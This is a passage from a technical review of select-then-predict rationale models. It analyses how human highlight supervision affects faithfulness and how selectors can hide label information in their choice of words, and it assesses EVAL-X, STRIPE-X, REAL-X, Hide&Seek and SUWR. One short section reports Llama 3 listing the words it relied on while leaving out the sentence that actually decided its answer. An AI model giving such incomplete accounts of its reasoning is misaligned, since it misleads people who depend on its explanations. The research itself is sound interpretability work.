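Chan and colleagues compared FRESH with FRESH+P, and A2R with A2R+P. The "+P" versions add highlight supervision. All four use BigBird, a BERT-like language model that can read up to 4,096 tokens.

This version of FRESH has no trained selector. Integrated gradients scores the words, and the highest-scoring words go directly to the predictor. FRESH+P has the same overlap scores and spreads, to the last printed digit on all five datasets, as DLM-P, the UNIREX variant whose separate selector trains only on highlights. The two models therefore presumably share a selector. If so, FRESH and FRESH+P differ by much more than one loss term, because FRESH uses words chosen by gradients and FRESH+P uses words chosen by a network that imitates annotators.

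A2R trains its selector and predictor together. During training, a second predictor takes the full attention-weighted text as input and helps guide the first predictor. A2R+P adds the highlight loss to this design, so A2R is the cleaner model to compare it with.

In both tables below, each score is an average over three runs, with the spread after the ± sign. The label score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the others, in per cent. Sufficiency is missing because it is zero by construction when the predictor reads only the selection. The column headed "Ratio" divides the change in comprehensiveness by its standard error,

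ratio = (c₊ − c₀) / √((s₊² + s₀²) / 3)

where c₊ and c₀ are the averages with and without highlights, and s₊ and s₀ are their spreads, treated as standard deviations. With three runs on each side, a ratio between about −2.8 and 2.8 falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

**FRESH**

| Dataset | Token F1, without | Token F1, with | Comprehensiveness, without | Comprehensiveness, with | Ratio | Label score, without | Label score, with |
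|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.219 ± 0.057 | 0.175 ± 0.043 | −1.1 | 78.8 ± 6.5 | 79.0 ± 5.2 |
| Movies | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.234 ± 0.034 | 0.193 ± 0.062 | −1.0 | 94.0 ± 1.4 | 74.8 ± 12.2 |
| CoS-E | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.037 ± 0.036 | 0.013 ± 0.021 | −1.0 | 24.8 ± 3.5 | 20.4 ± 0.7 |
| MultiRC | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.176 ± 0.029 | 0.000 ± 0.013 | −9.6 | 64.5 ± 3.4 | 38.4 ± 5.3 |
| e-SNLI | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.120 ± 0.075 | 0.143 ± 0.072 | +0.4 | 72.9 ± 8.7 | 73.4 ± 12.9 |

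**A2R**

| Dataset | Token F1, without | Token F1, with | Comprehensiveness, without | Comprehensiveness, with | Ratio | Label score, without | Label score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.283 ± 0.104 | 0.290 ± 0.016 | +0.1 | 79.4 ± 11.7 | 81.3 ± 0.5 |
| Movies | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.267 ± 0.050 | 0.267 ± 0.076 | 0.0 | 79.8 ± 7.1 | 73.2 ± 0.8 |
| CoS-E | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.014 ± 0.021 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | −1.1 | 21.8 ± 1.3 | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
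| MultiRC | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.010 ± 0.029 | 0.011 ± 0.024 | +1.0 | 36.4 ± 0.0 | 41.4 ± 8.7 |
| e-SNLI | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.053 ± 0.048 | 0.182 ± 0.097 | +2.1 | 52.7 ± 14.1 | 77.7 |

Training on human highlights increased the extractors' overlap with those highlights in all ten comparisons, usually by far more than the spread across runs. It also made A2R's selections more consistent from run to run. On Movies, the spread of A2R's token F1 fell from 0.26, which was larger than the average F1, to 0.01.

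Comprehensiveness shows no such pattern. With FRESH, it fell on four datasets and rose on e-SNLI. With A2R, it rose on three, fell on CoS-E and stayed the same on Movies. Of the ten changes, only the fall from 0.176 to 0.000 for FRESH on MultiRC is clearly larger than chance would produce.

### Two printing errors

The last label score in the A2R table is a correction. The UNIREX paper prints 77.31 ± 0.72 for A2R+P on e-SNLI twice, once as token F1 and once as label F1. The paper also rescales every score so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the rescaled label score for A2R+P is 0.656. The worst and best label scores on e-SNLI are 52.72 and 90.80, so the original score must have been

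52.72 + 0.656 × (90.80 − 52.72) = 77.7

The rescaled overlap score is consistent with a token F1 of 77.31, so the error is in the label score. The error is small, but the true spread is unknown.

The other error is in the sufficiency of FRESH+P on CoS-E, which the paper prints as 0.013 ± 0.021, the same figures as for comprehensiveness in the next column. The rescaled faithfulness score of 0.515 is consistent only with a sufficiency of zero, which the other select-then-predict models had. A2R and A2R+P also have identical comprehensiveness on Movies, 0.267, but this could easily be a coincidence, since their spreads differ.

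Ghasemi Madani and Minervini reprint these baseline results for CoS-E and e-SNLI in their REFER paper, including both errors, so their tables are not an independent measurement of the baselines.

### Comprehensiveness follows the label score

The one clear fall in comprehensiveness came with a collapse in the label score, from 64.5 to 38.4. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. On a task with two labels, suppose a predictor always gives the same answer and is right in a share p of cases. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for that label and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is

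p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.57, this is 36.3%. A2R without highlights scored 36.4% on MultiRC with no spread, which strongly suggests that each of its three predictors gave the same answer to every question. FRESH+P, at 38.4%, was probably not much better. A predictor that always gives the same answer has a comprehensiveness near zero whatever words the selector picks. The fall on MultiRC is therefore evidence that FRESH+P failed to learn the task, not that a working predictor had stopped relying on its selection.

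In both comparisons, the models did little better on CoS-E than random guessing, which gets 20% because each question has five possible answers. The four models scored between 20.4% and 24.8%, while classifiers that read the full text reached about 64%. The near-zero comprehensiveness scores on CoS-E therefore provide almost no information about the selections.

By contrast, A2R's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI rose from 0.053 to 0.182, the largest increase in either table, and its label score rose from 52.7 to 77.7. Across all ten comparisons, the correlation between the change in label score and the change in comprehensiveness is 0.91. Without FRESH on MultiRC and A2R on e-SNLI, it drops to 0.60. Ten points are too few for a precise estimate, and the label scores mix accuracy with F1. Still, how well the predictor learned its task seems to explain the changes in comprehensiveness better than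 how faithful the selections were.

Only three comparisons have working predictors with nearly equal label scores with and without highlight supervision: FRESH on SST, A2R on SST and FRESH on e-SNLI. Their comprehensiveness changed by −0.044, +0.007 and +0.023, respectively. These changes do not support the claim that highlight supervision generally makes selections more faithful, nor do they clearly show that it makes them less faithful.

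A large effect in either direction could also have gone undetected in these three comparisons. Their standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.06, so a change would have to exceed roughly 0.11 to 0.17 to be statistically significant. The comprehensiveness scores without highlights were only 0.12 to 0.28, so highlight supervision could have halved comprehensiveness in any of the three without producing a significant result.

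Another model in the UNIREX paper shows how much comprehensiveness can change when the selections hardly do. SGT trains a full-text classifier so that gradients explain it better, and SGT+P adds highlight supervision. On MultiRC, this supervision left overlap almost unchanged, with an AUPRC of 0.186 in both versions, but average comprehensiveness rose by 0.066, from 0.214 to 0.280, which is a larger change than any of the three above.

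### The same selections with two different readers

If FRESH+P and DLM-P share a selector, comparing their results is a useful check, because the selected words are the same and only the model that processes the text differs. DLM-P's classifier takes the full text as input, while FRESH+P's predictor takes only the selected words.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, DLM-P | Comprehensiveness, FRESH+P | Label score, DLM-P | Label score, FRESH+P |
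|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 | 0.175 | 94.9 | 79.0 |
| Movies | 0.024 | 0.193 | 95.8 | 74.8 |
| CoS-E | 0.180 | 0.013 | 64.1 | 20.4 |
| MultiRC | 0.127 | 0.000 | 69.9 | 38.4 |
| e-SNLI | 0.311 | 0.143 | 90.8 | 73.4 |

On Movies, the same selected words have a comprehensiveness of 0.024 with one predictor and 0.193 with the other. Redundant evidence could explain the low score, and a predictor that wasn't trained on the unselected text could explain part of the high one. On e-SNLI, the predictor with the lower score on Movies has the higher score. The selector alone could not explain both results.

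The combined faithfulness score in the UNIREX paper can hide low comprehensiveness in select-then-predict models, because it averages the rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, and these models usually get the maximum sufficiency score automatically. On CoS-E, A2R+P had the lowest comprehensiveness of any method (0.001) and an accuracy close to guessing, but its combined faithfulness score was 0.500. DLM-FP scored slightly lower, at 0.492, despite a comprehensiveness of 0.293 and an accuracy of 62.5%.

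Ghasemi Madani and Minervini find it interesting that A2R+P scores well on faithfulness although its training adds only a plausibility loss. On e-SNLI, they report a faithfulness score of 0.715, the average of 1 for sufficiency and 0.43 for comprehensiveness. The sufficiency score is automatically 1, which makes the high average much less surprising.

### Does highlight supervision cost accuracy?

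FRESH lost 19 points on Movies and 26 on MultiRC when Chan and colleagues added human highlights to its training. Other results suggest that such losses are not typical; if they were, highlight supervision would be hard to justify for any purpose.

ERASER's separately trained BERT baseline, which also learns its selections from highlights, had a label F1 of 0.860 on Movies and 0.633 on MultiRC. Adding highlights improved Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model on both datasets, by a wide margin on Movies. Jain and colleagues added highlights to their own version of FRESH and found no improvement on MultiRC, but they did not report a collapse.

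The MultiRC highlights contain the necessary information, since the full-text classifier in *What to Learn, and How* was more accurate with them alone than with the full text. When the paper randomly removed highlighted words, accuracy stayed above the full-text level until about 40% were missing. Randomly adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A selector that matches human highlights as well as FRESH+P's does should therefore give its predictor a reasonable chance of predicting correctly on MultiRC.

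The collapse may come from how FRESH+P trained. Its label score on Movies has a spread of 12.2 points, against 1.4 for FRESH, so some runs must have scored much higher than others. Hiding text from the predictor cannot explain the collapse, because FRESH also hides most of the text.

The damage tests also point to a weakness in the usual highlight loss, which gives equal weight to missed words and unnecessary ones. On MultiRC, missing a word is much worse. When the classifier read only the highlighted words, it gave the wrong label for about a quarter of the MultiRC examples. It got 27% of those right from the full text, so for about 7% of all examples, reading only the highlight turned a right answer into a wrong one. *What to Learn, and How* therefore proposes giving more weight to missed words and ignoring highlights that do not help. Its methods improved label accuracy over ordinary baselines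 by 3% on MultiRC, but by only 0.4% on e-SNLI.

Highlights can also leave out too much. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) trained classifiers to identify the primary site of a cancer from pathology reports. Those trained on 87,252 full reports did best, and those trained only on human highlights did worst, behind even those trained on the text outside the highlights. The experiment did not use a selector, but even one that reproduced these highlights perfectly would have selected poor training text for a classifier.

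The effect of human highlights on accuracy seems to depend on the dataset and the training method. The evidence does not show that highlights generally lower accuracy, and gains are usually small. Glockner and colleagues saw a large gain on Movies because their model had barely learned the task without highlights.

### More recent comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the faithfulness of the same select-then-predict model trained with and without human highlights. The closest recent studies either vary something other than the highlights or lack half of the comparison.

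*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* varied the weight of the highlight loss from 0 to 100. The intersection-over-union F1, a measure of plausibility, rose from 0.019 to 0.572. At the paper's chosen weight of 10, the model's comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, was 0.417, lower than that of some LIME explanations. The highlights train the attention weights of a classifier that reads the whole post, so even a complete set of faithfulness scores would not show what happens when the predictor receives only selected words.

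*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) uses a select-then-predict model to classify disaster posts, each with a text and an image, into five categories such as damage to infrastructure. The selector learns from annotators' highlights which words to select, and finds matching parts of the image by comparing their internal representations with those of the selected words. A second network predicts the category from the selected text and the image with its other parts blurred.

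The model reached a token F1 of 0.826. Nguyen and colleagues define comprehensiveness and sufficiency as falls in macro F1 rather than in probability, and report 0.514 and 0.072. Macro F1 falls sharply when the selection is removed, so the selected material matters for this task. However, they did not train a version without highlights, and their comparison models differ in too many other ways to substitute for one. RACLC, an earlier text-only model, had a slightly lower token F1 of 0.811. Of its two faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness was worse, at 0.475, and sufficiency was better, at −0.001.

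*Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) compares one model trained with and without highlights on three ERASER datasets. Without them, the F1 for finding the highlighted evidence fell from 93.9 to 56.1 on FEVER, from 78.3 to 34.8 on MultiRC and from 73.8 to 50.0 on Movies. Adding two training objectives meant to improve other properties of the explanations raised the Movies score to about 64 but lowered the FEVER score further. This suggests that training for other properties does not reliably make explanations more like human highlights. However, the scores measure only overlap with those highlights. The model also encodes the whole input at once, so its representations of the selected sentences may carry information from the rest of the text.

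## How the choice of words can reveal the label

A selection gives the predictor information through both the selected words and the selector's choice of those words over others. If the selector has already predicted the label, its choice can reveal the label even when the words themselves don't indicate it.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed an extreme case of this with images of handwritten digits. They used L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, and let the selector keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image. With all the other pixels blanked out, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given the whole image.

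The brightness of one pixel is nearly useless for telling a 3 from an 8. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can learn to pick one pixel for every 3 and a different one for every 8, and the predictor can learn which pixel goes with which digit. This is called encoding, where the selector's choice of a pixel or word carries more information about the label than the pixel or word itself.

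### Why one word can be enough

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input positions, and the training objective penalises every selected position, then the best solution selects at most one position per input.

The proof counts masks. An input with D positions has

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

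masks with at most n selected positions, where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of D. To name the label without using the content of the input, the predictor needs a different mask for each label. With n = 1 there are D + 1 masks, which is enough if there are D labels or fewer. Selecting more positions would cost more and could not improve predictions that are already perfect.

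If a selector can pick at most one word from the thirteen-word review of the film about Iran, it has 14 possible masks, which is enough to encode which of the two labels it predicts. For example, it could pick the first word of every favourable review and the second word of every unfavourable one. If it must pick exactly three words, there are 286 masks, enough to encode its confidence as well as its predicted label. Jethani and colleagues extend their proof to uncertain labels in this way. Requiring the three words to be consecutive does not remove the problem, because the phrase can still start at any of 11 positions.

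The proof describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. INVASE, another jointly trained method, mostly selected similar pixels for every digit. But the team's own jointly trained comparison model developed a partial code, marking some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none.

Blanking out the unselected words makes a code for the label easy to read, because the predictor's input shows which positions are blank. Deleting the unselected words and closing the gaps would hide their positions, but the number and kind of selected words could still encode the label.

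### A definition of encoding

A predictor that does well from a few words is not necessarily reading a code, because the words may simply be good evidence. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that separates the two cases. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the words there, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector picks exactly those positions. A selection is encoding if, for some selected words a that occur with positive probability,

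p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side is the probability of label y given the words alone, over all texts that have those words in those positions. The left-hand side is also conditioned on the selector having picked those words. If the two differ, the selector's choice adds information about the label.

Their main example has three bits, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When c is 1, the label matches a with probability 0.9. When c is 0, the label matches b with probability 0.9. The selector reads all three bits and selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

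Suppose the selector passes on a, and a is 1. It does this only when c is 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Someone who knew that a was 1, but not that the selector had picked it, would have to allow for both values of c. Half the time the label would follow a, and half the time it would follow b, which has nothing to do with a:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 comes from c, which the user never sees. If c changes while a and b stay the same, the selection switches from one bit to the other and the label may change too, but the user can't tell why from the selection.

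A selection encodes the label only if two conditions hold. Someone who sees only the selected words must be uncertain whether the selector would pick them, and learning that it did must change the probability of the label. A selector that always picks the same positions fails the first condition. One that chooses between two positions according to pure noise fails the second, because the noise is unrelated to the label.

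Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding. In *position-based* encoding, the location of the selected inputs indicates the label. In their example, a selector passes on a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. The diagnosis can be inferred from which fact was selected, even though neither fact is useful to a doctor.

In *prediction-based* encoding, the selector predicts the label from the whole text and then picks the word that most strongly suggests that label by itself. For example, a reviewer might write that the day was terrible but the film was "not great". The selector uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative, but passes on "terrible", which is a stronger negative word but describes the day.

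In *marginal* encoding, as in the three-bit example, the selector leaves out the part of the input that determines which other part matters. Puli and colleagues use a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, in which a patient with chest pain is tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan is the relevant evidence, while if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more relevant. A selector that shows only the scan or the X-ray omits the troponin level that made it relevant.

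Marginal encoding is the hardest to notice because the selected evidence is real and often sensible. Someone checking the selections for odd words or suspicious positions would find nothing wrong.

### Signs of encoding in text classifiers

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a "Trojan" if it carries information in a way its user would not expect. They tested text selections for this by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, that is, from the ones and zeros without the words. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

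| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| SST (two labels) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| AG News (topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

On IMDB, the jointly trained model's masks revealed far more about the label than those of FRESH, whose parts are trained separately. This fits the worry about joint training, but FRESH's masks still predicted the label better than chance. On the medical trials, FRESH's masks revealed more.

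A second probe counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and length of the selected text. Few users would expect these counts to be related to the content of a film review. On IMDB, they predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model with 57.8% accuracy and FRESH's with 52.5%. The same counts from the full reviews gave 51.2%.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the probes show only that a signal is available, and the predictor may not use it. Some of the signal could also be unrelated to which words were selected. A mask has one entry per word, so it reveals the length of the text, which may differ between favourable and unfavourable reviews. If a model predicts one label more often than the others, a probe can beat the chance figure by always guessing that label.

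Under Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, a mask-only probe can both miss encoding and report it where there is none. Suppose favourable reviews always say "good" in the first sentence and unfavourable ones always say "bad" in the last. A selector that picks these words produces masks that predict the label perfectly, but it isn't encoding, because the words already determine the label.

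The probe can also miss encoding. In the three-bit example, the mask depends only on c, and c alone does not predict the label. A mask-only probe would therefore have chance accuracy of 50%, even though the selection encodes. Low probe accuracy is weak evidence that a selector does not encode, especially if the concern is marginal encoding.

### Correlations that the selector creates

A selector can come to encode a label in its choice of words without first predicting that label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe how such a code can arise by chance during training, even on data where the meaningless parts of a text are unrelated to the label.

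Full stops appear in nearly all reviews, but selecting them can still reveal the label. If the selector happens to pick a full stop from 55% of favourable reviews and 45% of unfavourable ones early in training, and the two labels are equally common, a review with a selected full stop is favourable with probability 0.55. The predictor can learn this, and the selector can then lower the label loss by making the difference larger. Liu and colleagues show a favourable beer review from which a trained selector picked only a full stop, though they say they chose the example for effect. They call this a spurious correlation, but it also meets the definition of encoding, because a full stop has no connection with the label until the selector picks it.

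One experiment tested how readily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. The selector was trained only to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these random selections reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, close to that of a classifier trained on full reviews. Given the same selections, the full-text classifier was right only about 58% of the time. The selections apparently contained little sentiment, so the predictor must have learned something else.

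The predictor may have only memorised patterns in its training data, because it did poorly on new reviews. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the selections contain, since the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments. But memorised patterns can still do damage during joint training, because the selector learns from the predictor's performance on the training data. If meaningless patterns improve that performance, training can push the selector to keep supplying them.

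Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which picks words from the same review to push the predictor towards the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a favourable review, the attacker can pick full stops from unfavourable ones. The predictor is then trained to give each label equal probability on the attacker's selections, which should stop it from relying on full stops.

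When a favourable review contains the word "disappointed", the attacker may well pick that word, which is real evidence for the unfavourable label. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will still learn what the word means if it is at least as common in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones. They calculate that the predictor will eventually give the right label a probability of at least 0.75.

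With about 10% of the words selected, the remedy made the selections more plausible, raising their overlap with human highlights on beer appearance from an F1 of 0.488 to 0.578. The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence that the remedy works. The attacker often fooled the original predictor but succeeded only about half the time after the remedy. However, the remedy trains the predictor to resist this particular attacker, and another kind of code might still fool it. The text experiments also used only one random seed.

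### Scoring selections with an independent predictor

Any predictor trained on a selector's output, including a new one trained afterwards, can learn the selector's code, so retraining is not a safe test. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, instead trains a predictor on random selections, keeping or hiding each position in every training example by a coin toss. The mask is then independent of the label, so the predictor can learn only from the content that remains. In principle it learns p(y | x_v) for every set of positions v, which is the right-hand side of the definition above.

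The developer then gives this predictor the selections under test. On the digits, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the EVAL-X predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Accuracy with the one-pixel code fell close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

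EVAL-X also has the problem of unfamiliar input. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each pixel or word, EVAL-X will practically never be trained on a 784-pixel image with one visible pixel, or on a long film review with only the tenth of its words that a selector picks. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of eleven features. EVAL-X slightly underestimated performance but ranked the methods much as the separate models did. This check is infeasible for a 700-word review because it would need a model for every subset of the words.

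EVAL-X can also prefer an encoding selection to an honest one, even when its predictor is perfect. Its score, in the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. For the encoding selector in the three-bit example, the EVAL-X predictor receives the selected bit and gives the matching label a probability of 0.7. That label is correct 90% of the time, so the score is

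0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44

A selector that always picks c is not encoding, because its choice never varies. But c alone carries no information about the label, so the predictor gives each label probability 0.5 and the score is ln 0.5 = −0.69, which is lower than the encoding selector's score.

The next table adds two more selectors and two scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both scores use an ideal classifier that gives the correct probability for any subset of the bits. All the values follow from the example's probabilities.

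| What the selector passes on | Encoding? | EVAL-X | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if c is 1, otherwise b | Yes | −0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | No | −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Among the selectors limited to one bit, the encoding selector scores best on every measure. It has the same comprehensiveness score as the selector in the last row, which reveals everything relevant. This is evidence against using erasure scores to check for hidden information. A badly trained classifier is not the cause, since the classifier here is perfect.

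EVAL-X gives its best score to the selector in the last row. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. This guarantee doesn't apply when a length limit prevents any selection from reaching that score, as it usually will for short explanations of long texts.

### Penalising the hidden information

STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

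STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the choice of words gives no information about the label beyond what the selected words themselves give. The weight α sets the size of the penalty.

For the encoding selector in the three-bit example, the mutual information is about 0.10. With α = 20, the value used in the paper's experiments, the penalty lowers the selector's score from −0.44 to −2.48. The honest selectors have no penalty, so their scores do not change. An honest selection cannot score below the value for guessing from the label frequencies alone, here −0.69, so a selection that scores lower must be encoding, provided the estimates are accurate.

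Their proof shows that for any encoding selection and any honest one, some value of α ranks the honest one higher, but it does not give one value that works for all selections. Detecting very faint encoding requires a very large α, which also magnifies errors in estimating the penalty, so an honest selection may fail the test. Estimating the penalty requires training another model to predict the selector's choice from the selected words, with and without the label.

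Puli and colleagues also tried STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. Each review gave one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to judge the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69.

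This is marginal encoding in plain English. Llama 3 is not a select-then-predict model, and the reviews were artificial, so the result cannot show how common the problem is in ordinary selectors. But the listed adjectives would look like good explanations to anyone who did not read the last sentence.

### Training a predictor that cannot read the code

REAL-X, from the same paper by Jethani and colleagues, applies the idea behind EVAL-X to training. The predictor learns from random selections of words, and the selector learns to pick words that help that predictor. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, encoding the label in those choices would not help the selector.

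On the digits, REAL-X lost only seven points of accuracy under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best. The ranking shows that the radiologists found the selected regions useful for diagnosis, which is evidence of plausibility.

Researchers disagree about whether REAL-X solves the problem. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) say in *Hide&Seek* that it avoids leakage, but Puli and colleagues found that its selections encode the label. When they limited REAL-X to selecting one part of the input, its selections matched the marginal code on at least 80% of simulated examples and on every example in a task with pictures of cats and dogs.

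The three-bit example explains most of this disagreement. If the selector may pick only one bit, the encoding choice gets the best result from a predictor trained on random selections, as the EVAL-X column shows. REAL-X should therefore learn to pick a or b according to c. Its predictor doesn't read the code and gives its predicted label a probability of 0.7, which is what the visible bit alone justifies. But that label is right 90% of the time, because the selector used c to choose the bit. The predictor uses the selected bit as a user would expect, but the user still can't see why the selector chose it.

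With a looser limit, REAL-X gains by selecting c as well. Ellinson and colleagues tested this case with eleven features, one of them a switch that determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X selected the switch every time, while INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that figures near 50% can follow from the training objective itself. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks on warm and cool days. A jointly trained selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". This code scores better on the training objective because it uses one fewer feature on warm days and is just as accurate. In their experiments, the switch, which plays the role of temperature, had two equally likely states, so such a code could omit it half the time. Nearly all the relevant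 features that INVASE missed were switches. It found 83% to 90% of the relevant features, and counting the missing switches as found would have raised this to at least 99.8%.

Hide&Seek keeps joint training but fills the unselected positions with random values from other examples instead of blanks. If the replacements look exactly like real data, the predictor has no way to detect which positions the selector picked, so the selector can no longer use those positions to signal the label. With this method, the median rate of selecting the switch rose to 100%.

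Doing the same with text would be hard. The guarantee requires replacements that fit the selected values, but in practice Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently. This worked on tables of numbers, even with strongly correlated features. But independently drawn words would rarely fit the words around them, and a language model could probably learn to spot them. Hide&Seek also mixes each value with its replacement in varying proportions instead of removing it completely, so it would lose the architectural guarantee.

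### Selecting without looking ahead

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, go further and ask for a selector that passes on no hidden information. They distinguish label leakage, which is essentially encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, from feature leakage, where the choice reveals something about unselected parts of the input. They prove that a selector has neither kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the content of that selection, so that changing an unselected word never changes the chance of making the same selection.

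Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by selecting step by step:

1. The selector starts with everything hidden and picks a first position. Since it has no information yet, it must use the same rule for every input.
2. It reads what it has picked and decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, it picks further positions using only what it has already read, and it can never take a pick back.
4. When it stops, the predictor receives everything it has read.

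In the three-bit example, SUWR could always read c first and then a or b. The user would see both bits, as in the last row of the table.

Oosterhuis and colleagues compared methods on a small problem with ten binary features, where they could closely estimate the highest accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, another selection method, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. On images of clothing, SUWR was clearly more accurate than REAL-X with the same number of visible patches.

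A method can exceed the limit without hiding the label. Suppose the label is the product of two bits, and a selector reads both and shows a single zero if either is zero. That zero determines the label, so nothing about the label is hidden. But when the selector shows only the second bit because the first was not zero, its choice reveals the first bit, which counts as feature leakage. This selector shows 1.25 bits on average, while a step-by-step selector shows 1.5 because it has to read one bit before deciding whether it needs the other. REAL-X's results could be partly due to harmless savings of this kind, but TabNet's could not.

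The stricter condition has a serious drawback for explanations of text. The blind first step suits tables, where a given column always means the same thing, and centred images, where the middle usually shows the object. In a film review, the verdict can be anywhere, and a selector that is not allowed to look ahead would have to read through plot summary to find it, then show the user everything it had read. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on numbers and images but not on text.

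An ordinary selector that reads a whole review and picks out "disappointed" will nearly always fail their condition, because a stronger remark elsewhere would have changed its choice. It would still meet the definition from Puli and colleagues, as long as the choice of that word gives no information about the label beyond what the word itself gives.

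## Whether imitating human highlights removes the hidden information

Training a selector on human highlights penalizes it for picking words that annotators did not mark. This could make it harder for the selector to encode the label, which means revealing more through its choice of words than the words themselves reveal. For example, annotators do not mark full stops as evidence that a film is good, so a selector that imitates them should not pick full stops either. But annotators mark words to support a particular label, and a selector that imitates them well may first have to predict that label.

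### The case that imitation helps

The label loss does not penalise a selector for picking the first word of every favourable review and the second word of every unfavourable one, but the highlight loss does. If annotators mark the first word in one review out of ten, a selector that assigns that word a probability of 0.1 has an average highlight loss of 0.33 on it, compared with 2.08 for a probability of 0.9.

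*The Explanation Game* (2020) shows why joint training needs a restriction of this kind. One network, the explainer, picks words to convey a classifier's decision, and a simple model, the layperson, tries to recover the decision from those words. To stop the two from settling on a trivial code during joint training, the researchers barred the explainer from using stopwords such as "the" and hid the classifier's decision from it most of the time.

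Even so, the explainer's words seem to have conveyed more to the model than to people. On pairs of sentences from SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends, the layperson model recovered the classifier's decision 93.5% of the time from fewer than three words of the first sentence and the whole of the second. People given the same material recovered it only 58% of the time. With human highlights in place of the explainer's words, the model recovered the correct label in 83.5% of cases and people in 83.25%. This suggests that human highlights contain less information that only a model can use. However, the team left out neutral pairs, whose highlights most obviously give away the label, because they have no highlights in the first sentence. On film reviews, people understood the jointly trained explainer almost as well as the model did, so joint training does not always produce a code that people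 cannot read.

Training the selector and predictor separately on human highlights is a stronger safeguard than adding a highlight loss to joint training. It removes the feedback between them that can turn a chance preference for full stops into a code. Even if the selector picks more full stops in favourable reviews, the predictor could not have learned what they indicate, because it trained only on human highlights.

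This rules out a private code that the two networks develop together, but not a code already present in the human highlights.

### What a good imitator has to infer

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treated a label and its highlights as the result of two steps. Leaving out the parameters of their model, the probability of both is

P(y, h | x) = P(y | x) P(h | x, y)

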